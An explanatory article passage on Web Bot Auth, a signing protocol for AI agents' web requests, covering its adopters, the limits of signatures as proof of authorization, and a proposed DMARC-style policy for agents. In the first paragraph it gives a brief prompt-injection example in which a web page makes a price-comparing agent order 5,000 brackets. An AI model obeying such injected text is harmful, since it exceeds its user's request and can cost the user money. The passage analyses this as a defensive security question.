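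Web Bot Auth doesn't specify what an agent is allowed to do. Meunier and Major write that a valid digital signature doesn't show "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". Suppose an employee asks an agent to compare the prices of steel brackets, and a prompt injection on a web page makes it order 5,000 of them. The agent signs the order like any other request, so the shop's signature check succeeds. An agent can add a signed note about its intentions, but the protocol doesn't define what the note should contain or who could vouch for it. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets agents publish their purpose and expected request rate, but these are the operator's own claims.

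### Who uses it

Companies began using Web Bot Auth before it was a standard. An IETF working group adopted its first draft in September 2026. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its agents' requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which deliver or protect other companies' websites, verify them. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs requests by default. Only some of Google's agents use the protocol, and they don't yet sign every request, according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Google advises websites to keep checking internet addresses too.

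A digital signature may also identify only the platform, not the customer using it. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that AgentCore used one key for the whole service, although Amazon planned to give customers their own keys later. Until then, a website can't use the signature to tell an honest AgentCore customer from a dishonest one. Email authentication has the same problem with free email providers, whose honest and dishonest users share a domain.

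In November 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), announced that its web firewall would automatically allow traffic from agents verified with Web Bot Auth. This keeps website owners from blocking useful agents by mistake, but it treats proof of identity as a reason to grant access. Operators of abusive agents can publish keys for their own domains, just as spammers adopted SPF early. Adopters have announced what they sign or verify, but nobody seems to have measured yet how much impersonation or abuse the protocol prevents.

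### Proposals for a DMARC for agents

A website cannot tell who sent an unsigned request. Even if OpenAI signed every request its agents sent, it could not use Web Bot Auth to tell websites to refuse unsigned requests that use its name. DMARC solved a similar problem in email by letting a domain's owner publish a policy for messages that fail authentication.

*Leveraging DMARC in the Context of the Modern AI and MCP-Enabled Enterprise* (Amoroso and Garcia-Tobar, 2026) proposes extending DMARC's approach to AI agents. Agents would sign the messages they exchange, receivers would check that the domain an agent claims matches the one they have verified, and a policy would determine whether to reject or isolate messages that fail. Garcia-Tobar founded the DMARC company Valimail and advises DigiCert, which published the paper.

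The paper calls for standards but doesn't specify a protocol or report any tests. It says DMARC alone would not be enough and proposes combining it with authorization and continuous monitoring of what agents do. Authorization is the harder part to borrow from email, because DMARC doesn't specify what a sender may ask for. If one company's agent asks another's to change a delivery address, a matching domain would show which company's agent sent the request, but not whether anyone at that company had approved the change.
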